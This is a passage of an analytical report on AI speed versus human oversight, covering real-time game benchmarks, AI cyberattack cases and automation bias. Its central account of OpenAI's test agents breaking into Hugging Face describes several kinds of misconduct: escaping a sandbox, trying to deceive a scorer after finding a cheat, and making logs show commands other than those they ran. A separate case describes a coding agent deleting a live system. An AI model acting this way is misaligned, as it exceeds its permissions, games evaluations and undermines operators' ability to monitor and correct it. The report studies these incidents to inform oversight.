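| 200% | 18 | 9 |
| 300% | 25 | 7 |
| 400% | 31 | 2 |
| 500% | 37 | 0 |

Ten games per speed is a small sample, but a fall from ten wins to none is too large to be luck. Leong concluded that the model kept making the right decisions and lost because they came too late. The claim that delay caused the losses is more convincing than the claim that the decisions were right. Nearly 14 minutes into one game that went badly, the model had 12,120 minerals to spend and an army of worker units, but it described this as the early game and ordered four more workers.

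A reader of the results objected that nobody had trained the model to play slowly. A sensible slow player would build defences that fire without orders and focus on the economy and long-term strategy. GPT-3.5 didn't play this way, so the trial may make slow AI systems look weaker, and therefore safer, than they are. Leong replied that later reasoning models might detect that they were too slow and change their strategy without special training.

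### Planners and reactors

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three simple games that advance at a fixed rate. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic. In Snake, it eats food that soon disappears while avoiding walls and its own body. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a scripted partner.

The games measure time in tokens so the results don't depend on the computer's speed. The game moves one step for every 32,000 tokens the model writes at the lowest pressure, and every 4,000 at the highest. Even the highest-pressure limit is generous, because each token took about 0.047 seconds on DeepSeek's own service, which gives the model more than three minutes per step.

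Wen and colleagues compared three kinds of player. The planning agent was a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned without a time limit and then produced several moves at once. The reactive agent was DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length and produced one move per step. The third, AgileThinker, ran both together, and the reactive agent read the planning agent's unfinished reasoning before each move. The table shows each player's average score over the three games at medium difficulty. A score of 1 is the best result any player achieved.

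| Tokens per step | Planning | Reactive | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planner was the best of the three when it had plenty of time, but under time pressure it was nearly useless because it was carrying out plans for positions that no longer existed. At 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, typically because it went for the nearest food and trapped itself. The combined player's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

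Wen and colleagues also had the slow model write a program to play for it, like the script an AI might leave behind at the waterworks. This worked well in Freeway, where a simple search finds the way across, and the programs scored 0.94 at the lowest pressure. In Snake they never scored above 0.24. In Overcooked, one program left the cook standing still, holding an onion, because every pot was full.

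Nearly all of these results come from DeepSeek models, because the combined player needs access to a model's reasoning, which most other companies hide. A newer DeepSeek model showed the same general pattern.

### A safe turn that arrives too late

Pan and colleagues tested more recent models against a real clock. Their RealtimeBench has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, and it scores progress from 0 to 100. The models receive a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal actions.

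The effect of the clock is clearest in two models. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, a "decision model" that scores the options on a list instead of writing text, took about half a second.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 |
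| Tetris | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 |
| Temple | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 |
| River | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 |
| Bird | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.51 | 28.3 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1-sol was better in five of the six games when the games paused for its responses, and worse in all six when they kept running. Its live score in Snake amounts to one piece of food in ten games. The snake moves every 667 milliseconds, so it moved 21 times in the 14 seconds the model typically took to respond.

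Much shorter delays can also be fatal. In one game of Snake:

1. The snake is heading down. At tick 201 of the game clock the model sees the board and chooses to turn left, which is safe from where the snake is.
2. The response takes 824 milliseconds. By then the snake has already moved one square further down.
3. The turn takes effect from the new square. At tick 203 the snake runs into a decoy, a piece of false food that kills it.

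The model had chosen correctly for the board it saw, and a response 160 milliseconds sooner would have been in time.

Speed alone wasn't enough to get the top score either. The fastest of the 13 models took a quarter of a second and scored 7.42, while the highest-scoring model took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62.

The effect of a delay in these games depends on how much the world changes during one response, which varies greatly between tasks. At the waterworks, a 19-second delay uses about 3% of the ten minutes, so GPT-6.1-sol could make about 30 decisions before the tank was lost. A model that plays Snake very badly can therefore still respond quickly enough to control the pumps.

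### People on the same clock

RealtimeBench has no human players. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with almost the same name, used the same tasks to test 12 models and 27 people recruited online. The tasks were 20 games and 30 exercises on imitation websites, such as winning an auction before the bidding closed.

In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best model 31.7%. On the websites, people succeeded 7.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52.2%. The averages, weighted by the number of tasks, are about 33% for people and 44% for Astra, the best model overall.

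The games are direct evidence against the first premise of the speed argument, at least for current models and quick reactions. The people, who were not skilled players, acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds.

The website result, which favours the AI, is a poor guide to how it would compare with trained operators. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules, whereas a crew at a waterworks already knows its pumps. The set-up also helped the models a little. They received a labelled list of everything they could click on, and the clock stopped while the computer carried out their clicks, whereas people had to find the button and move the mouse. But a kind of emergency new to the crew would be more like the website tasks, because they would have to read and work things out while time ran short.

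### How much thinking is worth the wait

Tang and colleagues also varied how much six of the models reasoned. More reasoning helped all six when the clock was paused, but had mixed effects when it kept running. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused and 14% with it running, while Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70% and 24%.

Some of this drop was due to slow servers. To remove that effect, Tang and colleagues used a third clock, which advanced one second for every 64 tokens the model wrote. Claude then completed 30% and Gemini 34%. Both did better than on the live clock but were still far below 70%, so a large part of the drop came from how much the models write before they act.

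The best balance between speed and accuracy depends on the task. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got faster responses by using smaller models or storing their weights less precisely, which also makes them less accurate. In the fighting game Street Fighter, the win rate rose as responses got faster, then fell once the model became too inaccurate. Errors mattered more in simulated share trading, because a fast but wrong trade loses money.

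The simulated rescue in *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these tests to a real emergency. Models had to save objects from fire, flood and wind, and were scored on the share of the objects' value they rescued. When the simulation paused while the models thought, GPT-5 saved 48% on average and the much older GPT-3.5 saved 37%. When it kept running, GPT-5 saved 21% and GPT-3.5 saved 25%. GPT-5 took 4.0 seconds per decision and GPT-3.5 took 2.5, so GPT-5 had time for nine actions and GPT-3.5 for eleven. GPT-5 also kept switching between objects to fetch.

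The four-point lead is small, and the simulation heavily penalizes slow models because they stand still while computing their next action. But the weaker model was clearly no longer at a disadvantage.

### Training against the clock

The StarCraft objection was that a model might play much better under time pressure if somebody trained it to. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on Snake and on Frogger, a game about crossing a road. They made three changes to the usual training:

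- The game kept running while the model reasoned.
- Each new position of the game reached the model in the middle of its reasoning, so that it could change its mind.
- The game started slowly and sped up as training went on.

At the fastest speed, one step per 50 tokens, a model trained on a waiting game earned 2% of the possible reward in Snake. The first change raised this to 55%, the second to 60% and the third to 85%. The objection therefore looks right. A model that fails under time pressure may lack practice rather than ability, so its failure is weak evidence of what it could do after training.

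Schneider and colleagues also distinguished between Frogger games lost through a bad move and games lost because the model was run over while still thinking. On a task that none of the models had been trained on, again at one step per 50 tokens, the model from the waiting game never made a bad move but lost every game by being too slow. Another model, which had to answer within the limit, was never late but lost 76% of its games through bad moves. The model with the new training lost 19% through delay and 12% through bad moves, and won the rest.

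Across both games and all speeds, the new method earned 33% more reward on average than the best method without real-time training, and 55% more on tasks it had not practised. The tests covered only one small model in two flat, simple games. The method also requires control over how fast the world runs during training, which is easy in a simulator but impossible at a working plant.

### A slow planner with a fast actor

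The other way to avoid the trade-off is to divide the work, as AgileThinker does. Wen and colleagues found that this kept most of the planner's quality at moderate speeds. But when Schneider and colleagues tested AgileThinker on their own games, it earned only 18% of the reward on unpractised tasks, the same as the slow model alone.

The speed of the games probably explains most of the difference. Wen and colleagues allowed at least 4,000 tokens per step, while Schneider and colleagues allowed at most 400. The fast half of the pair needs time to read the plan and choose a move, and in the original experiments it did best with 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per step. Schneider and colleagues also built their pair from the small model trained on a game that waited for each move, so neither half had practised under time pressure.

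In the simulated rescues, Zheng and colleagues got good results with a pair whose fast half was much quicker. One model lists several objects in order of priority, a simple program fetches them one after another, and a second model checks in the background whether the plan still makes sense. The pair saved 44% of the value, close to the 48% that GPT-5 saved when the simulation paused while it worked. Some of the gain came from extra training on 1,000 examples, which alone raised GPT-3.5 from 25% to 35%.

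In conversation, the fast half can start talking right away. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports that the user heard a first response about 67% sooner this way. In a small trial with live speech, a fuller version of the system cut the average delay by only 19%.

Pan and colleagues moved the slow thinking to the time between games. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused copies of the game, and wrote short instructions for Jev to follow, such as releasing Mario's jump button before starting another jump, or keeping an escape route open in Snake. Pan and colleagues kept new instructions only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks.

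After two rounds, Jev's live score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The practice was essential to this improvement. In a one-round comparison, the score was 13.08 with instructions that GPT-6.1-sol wrote just from reading about the failures, and 19.35 with the full method. The final instructions also helped three other models, although one got worse at Tetris and Temple.

Even so, 24.19 is below the 28.3 that Jev scored without any teaching when the games waited for it, and far below GPT-6.1-sol's 43.9. Pairing recovers a good part of the points lost when the games don't wait, but in these games it still falls far short of a model that can reason both deeply and quickly.

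Faster hardware might shorten these delays. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip design that, by its designers' figures, would produce tokens 43 times faster than a GPU and finish a full turn of reasoning in 57 milliseconds. The same speedup would cut GPT-6.1-sol's time from 19 seconds to 0.44, slightly less than Jev takes now. However, a single chip built for a small model may not be able to run a large one.

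An AI planning to drain the tank could use the teaching method beforehand to improve the script it left behind, if it had a simulation to practise on. The operators could also use the method, by having a slow model they trusted go through years of alarms and write the rules for a fast program that cuts off the pumps.

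## AI agents in real computer networks

Physical delays matter less in an attack on a computer network than almost anywhere else, so if thinking speed decides crises, the effect should be clearest there. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and work through a task by themselves, broke into several real networks. Investigators have reconstructed one of these attacks almost minute by minute.

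### Thirty-two steps against no defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network to measure how far a model can carry an attack alone. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack, completing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

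A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. The second simulation imitates a network that controls industrial equipment, so it is more like a waterworks than the first.

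The 20 hours are an estimate of a person's working time, whereas AISI counts the models' work in steps and tokens. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. A model would take 23 days to write that many one after another at 50 tokens per second. However, much of such a budget normally goes to reading, which is far faster. The test therefore shows that a model can carry out a long plan, but not how its speed compares with a person's.

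The same caution applies to AISI's estimates of progress, which track the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish, measured in human working time. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then every 4.7 months, and that the newest models exceeded even the faster trend.

The simulated network also had nobody defending it, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

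### Thirty targets and a few approvals

In real attacks, the AI faces defenders, and a person often directs it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to attempt espionage against about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the group works for the Chinese state. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at four to six points in each campaign to make decisions such as when to move from looking around to breaking in, or which data to take. At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second.

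In one of Anthropic's worked examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, then a person takes two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the next stage. The review lengthens that stage by at most 17%. The attackers lost little time to human approval because each approval covered hours of work. Approving an AI's actions one command at a time would slow it far more.

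Claude made several requests per second, but it didn't make good decisions at that rate. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so its operators had to check what it told them. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, and outside security researchers complained that it published too little detail to verify them. If the figures are right, they are mainly evidence of scale, since a few people could run about 30 operations. Anthropic took about ten days to map the campaign and close the accounts, so a much slower attacker would have had time to do damage too.

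A second case is similar but less well sourced. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a page on an unofficial wiki, describes one operator who used two AI systems against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks, an average of more than five days per target. The AI apparently let one person do a team's work, at a pace that left defenders plenty of time to respond if they noticed.

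### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack and had confined them to test environments without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, an internal research model trained to be very persistent was mainly responsible.

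The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages and reach the internet through flaws in it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board joined the attack. Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

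The timeline below combines the accounts of OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face. All times are in UTC.

| Time | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to OpenAI's package store | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Found the intrusion and rebuilt the store |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet through the rebuilt store | |
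| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face server | |
| 12 July, early | Had administrator-level access in several Hugging Face clusters | |
| 13 July | Took their last recorded action at 14:14 | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Were spreading through OpenAI's own network | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert |
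| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI began stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents |

### Who was slow at Hugging Face

The agents gained administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of servers, less than 13 hours after they first ran a command on one server. Their last recorded action came 46 hours after that first command. Agents working at a third of the speed would have needed up to 39 hours to gain the same access, so they could still have done it before Hugging Face shut them out.

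Many of the agents' runs, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified, ended at about the start of 12 July. METR doesn't know why. A slower group might have lost its coordinators before it got very far, so the agents' pace may have mattered for a reason unrelated to the defenders.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so Sunday at the earliest and probably Monday. The agents had broken in on Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Nothing in the reports suggests that the agents chose a weekend deliberately, but they benefited from the timing much as a deliberate attacker would have.

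The agents did sometimes react quickly to the defenders. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes them rebuilding their access whenever defenders closed one path. This is the closest real case to the AI at the waterworks that opens a new connection each time the crew cuts the old one. The tactic worked for a while, then failed when Hugging Face closed the remaining paths.

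Hugging Face also used AI to respond faster. A language model that sorts its security alerts helped flag the intrusion, and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that usually takes days. The company first tried commercial models for this analysis, but they refused because the logs looked like an attack. It switched to an open model on its own machines, and now advises others to have one ready before an incident.

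### Alerts that came in time

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own report describes signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders looked into an alert and linked it to the ExploitGym test. They also found that agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. In terms of the response-time sum, the failure came at the deciding stage, after responders had noticed the problem.

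The second chance came when the store failed. OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online at 01:16 on 6 July, with the known weaknesses fixed, and resumed its cyber tests the next day. Agents reached the internet through it less than 47 hours after it came online. The incident responders hadn't grasped the importance of the message board, so they fixed the store and kept running the agents.

The events of 19 July give the clearest comparison between the two sides, because OpenAI's report has times for both. After the alert at 12:03, the agents:

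- read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, at 14:43
- took control of the machine underneath their test environment at 15:59
- created an administrator account at 16:48
- solved a hacking task at 17:34

Responders began stopping the runs three minutes later, at 17:37. They deleted the administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, eight hours after an agent created it.

Stopping the runs within two and a half hours of the alert would have prevented all four. That is much longer than the ten minutes at the waterworks. The agents made progress about once an hour, which is slow enough for people to keep up with if they act on the first alert.

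These agents also had a head start, because earlier agents had left keys and code in the store. The later agents, which ran on a different internal model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, found the keys and code and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents had in effect prepared the way, whether or not they meant to.

OpenAI took longer still to work out what had happened outside its own network. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. Three days later, its responders found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The two companies had been investigating the same attackers. By then, nine days had passed since the first access, and faster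 or slower agents would not have changed that delay.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company is judging its own product in hindsight, and it assumes that somebody would have acted on the alert, which didn't happen on 27 June. OpenAI is therefore also working on an automatic limit that would end a test if the person on call didn't answer quickly.

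### Compared with human intruders

The agents took many actions, but their pace was less remarkable. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. On the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

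One person at a keyboard can enter commands at that rate for a while, but nobody could do it for days without sleep or while also following the message board. Agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, about one every six seconds on average. These rates are rough because the log is incomplete and a single action may start a whole program.

Breakout time, a standard measure security companies use for human intruders, is how long they take to get from the first machine they control to another. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* puts the average for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds.

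| Intruder | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest criminal group in 2025 | First machine to the next | 27 seconds |
| Average criminal group in 2025 | First machine to the next | 29 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents | First command on one Hugging Face server to confirmed commands on several | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents | First command to administrator-level access in several clusters | Under 13 hours |

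OpenAI's agents were almost four times slower than the average criminal group on the closest available measure. The comparison is rough because the agents partly repeated their original break-in instead of moving from machine to machine, and Hugging Face may have been a harder target than most. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the agents moved too fast for people to follow.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, draw a much stronger conclusion from CrowdStrike's 27 seconds and a 22-second figure from Mandiant, another security company. They argue that any process that needs a person to notice, evaluate and act is bound to fail in so little time. That is true for 27 seconds, but this is the fastest recorded time for an intruder to reach a second machine, which is usually an early step in an attack. Mandiant's figure is for one group of intruders handing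 access to another, which simple scripts can do. Both figures show how fast human criminals can work with ordinary software, and AI may have had little to do with either.

An attack on 10 May 2026 left defenders less time. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that the security company Sysdig recorded an intruder, apparently an AI agent, going from first break-in to copying a database in under an hour. Speed plausibly mattered there. A team that took five and a half hours to respond, as OpenAI did on 19 July, would have been too late to stop the copying, while one that responded within 20 minutes would have had a fair chance of stopping it.

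SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new in the Hugging Face attack, but its methods were familiar. The recorded times are better evidence of autonomy than of speed. Hundreds of agents worked through a weekend without anyone directing them, which a criminal group could not easily have arranged with people.

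### A deletion and a thirteen-hour outage

An AI agent can do damage without a sustained campaign. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at Amazon's cloud computing business in December 2025. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it. The service was down for 13 hours. Amazon has blamed the permissions a person had given the agent.

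The agent's plan was bad and gave it no advantage over people. But a deletion can take effect within seconds, and the repair took most of a day. Staff supervising the agent without approving each action would have had very little time to object, however alert they were. A rule that a person must approve any deletion of a live system would probably have prevented the outage, while adding a short wait.

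### A cheat they never used

OpenAI's agents were capable hackers, but their overall plan was much less impressive. They found flaws in the package store that its makers didn't know about, and combined small weaknesses into a route through another company's network.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. They didn't use this method because they believed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the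 first night.

Hundreds of agents didn't correct the mistake, even after several more days of thought. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't easily find out whether the answer had passed, and further thinking didn't provide that information. The agents also resembled the chess engine that played worse when it searched more, because it assumed a careful opponent.

Working as a group helped the agents in some ways. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would produce useful information for the group. METR thinks the group got results that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, however long it ran. But the coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", some agents crashed their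 own machines, and by 13 July the group still had no general way past the scorer.

Most worrying for an operator, some agents learned to make the log show a different command from the one they had run. METR found clear signs of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests, and can't rule out that it missed better-hidden cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. The deception was aimed at the scorer, with little sign that it was aimed at people. But if agents used the same skill in an attack, operators would need longer to notice it, because they would first have to check whether their records were accurate.

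Two technically expert companies lost days to agents whose central plan rested on a misunderstanding. An AI evidently doesn't need superhuman planning to get past operators who notice late or decide to wait. These incidents are weak evidence of how a superhuman planner would fare against operators who notice early. Such a system might find a much shorter route and cut 13 hours to minutes. It would presumably also avoid the clumsy scanning that set off the alert of 27 June and the flood of activity that crashed the package store a week later. Investigators can study only the attacks that somebody detected, so a quieter attacker might not appear in their records at all.

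## Human operators beside fast machines

One reply to the speed argument is that people would be watching the system and stop it. Psychologists and safety engineers have studied this kind of supervision for decades, in cars, cockpits, hospitals and missile batteries. Nearly all the machines they studied were far less capable than a superhuman AI, and none was trying to mislead anyone. People's failures to supervise these machines are therefore strong evidence against the reply, much stronger than their successes are in its favor.

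### Taking back the wheel

A car that drives itself on a motorway may need its driver to take over when it meets something it can't handle. In a typical simulator experiment, the car sounds an alarm, and researchers time how long the driver takes to steer or brake. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower with a phone or tablet in their hands, and faster if the danger was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

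Takeover times vary much more when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take over at their own pace, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers also need time to regain control after they take the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds before their steering became steady.

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
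| Average first response to an alarm | 2.7 seconds | 81 m |
| Slowest driver under no time pressure | 25.7 seconds | 771 m |
| Steering becomes steady | 35–40 seconds | 1,050–1,200 m |

People given less warning react sooner but less well. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave some drivers seven seconds' warning of a collision and others five. The drivers with five seconds decided faster but generally drove worse.

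These times are close to the best people can manage. The alarm alerts drivers to the problem at once, and they already know how to drive. The crew at the waterworks needs three minutes just to notice the falling water and rule out a faulty sensor.

### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias makes it harder to supervise a machine that seems to be working than to respond to an alarm, which at least alerts a driver to a problem.

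Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced when something needed attention. On six occasions, the aid failed to announce a problem that the gauges showed plainly. Students without the aid caught 97% of these problems, while students with it caught 59%. On six other occasions, the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, and students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

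Professionals make the same mistake. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

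Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Other studies have found smaller effects. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed research on software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The size of the effect depends on the task, so neither figure would apply directly to a control room.

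People who watch a machine work also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening around them and what it implies. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with different amounts of automation. When the automation failed, those who had relied fully on it understood the situation less well than those who had been making the decisions themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave people the rare emergencies, so people lose the practice they need to handle those emergencies well.

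### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the person is only on the loop. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode's logic came from an older system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He says the Army came to depend on the automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to handle each step.

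During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. None of the nine did any damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

On 22 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. A British defence minister told Parliament that several things had gone wrong, including the failure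 of the Tornado's identification equipment (Caplin, 2004).

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would get a second look before anything fired. It didn't work:

1. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile.
2. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that crews should prepare.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
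4. The missile searched for a ballistic missile where none existed, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

The machine's speed alone does not explain either case. The operators who attacked the Tornado had a minute and would have done better to use more of it. The officer in the second case gave an order without knowing, or without remembering, what the machine would do next.

The operators also faced a difficult statistical problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were only nine enemy missiles. Patriot's two mistakes amounted to about one in 20,500 flights, but they were 18% of its 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When real attacks are very rare, a large share of alarms can be false even if the system hardly ever makes a mistake, so crews need to learn to doubt it.

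An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened. A general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and he doubts that any amount of training would make people reliable supervisors.

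Adding more human control also had a drawback. After the second accident, the Air Force insisted on authorising every Patriot shot. That would often have taken too long against a ballistic missile, so in Hawley's view it effectively removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, which is reasonable for slow targets but doesn't help with fast ones.

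### Twenty seconds per name

People may also check a machine's output too quickly when nothing forces them to hurry. *'Lavender'*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine in April 2024, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who described an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers believed the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

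The Israeli army disputed this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that analysts had to check each target independently. Outsiders can't verify either version.

If the account is accurate, officers spent only 20 seconds on each name because the system produced names faster than they could examine them properly, and their superiors wanted the names processed. The machine's speed on any one case mattered little, since a suspect's file would still be there after an hour. A human formally approved each name, but at 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 an hour, including 18 mistakes if the officer caught none.

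### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent can create the same pressure in an office. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. In their account, an agent keeps asking for permission, and its user, who also wants the work finished, gradually stops reading the requests. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice and becomes worse at spotting mistakes. If the developer then trains the agent on those careless approvals, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

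The volume of work alone makes careful approval difficult. The agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face had 17,600 recorded actions. One person would need about 98 hours to approve that many at 20 seconds each.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper includes no new experiment, and some of its evidence is programmers' own descriptions of losing concentration. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed similarly said that operators review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, but these are also opinions.

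The best measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland before and after they began using an AI tool that points out growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so other changes could explain part of the drop. The drop is still worrying because it appeared within months and among experienced doctors.

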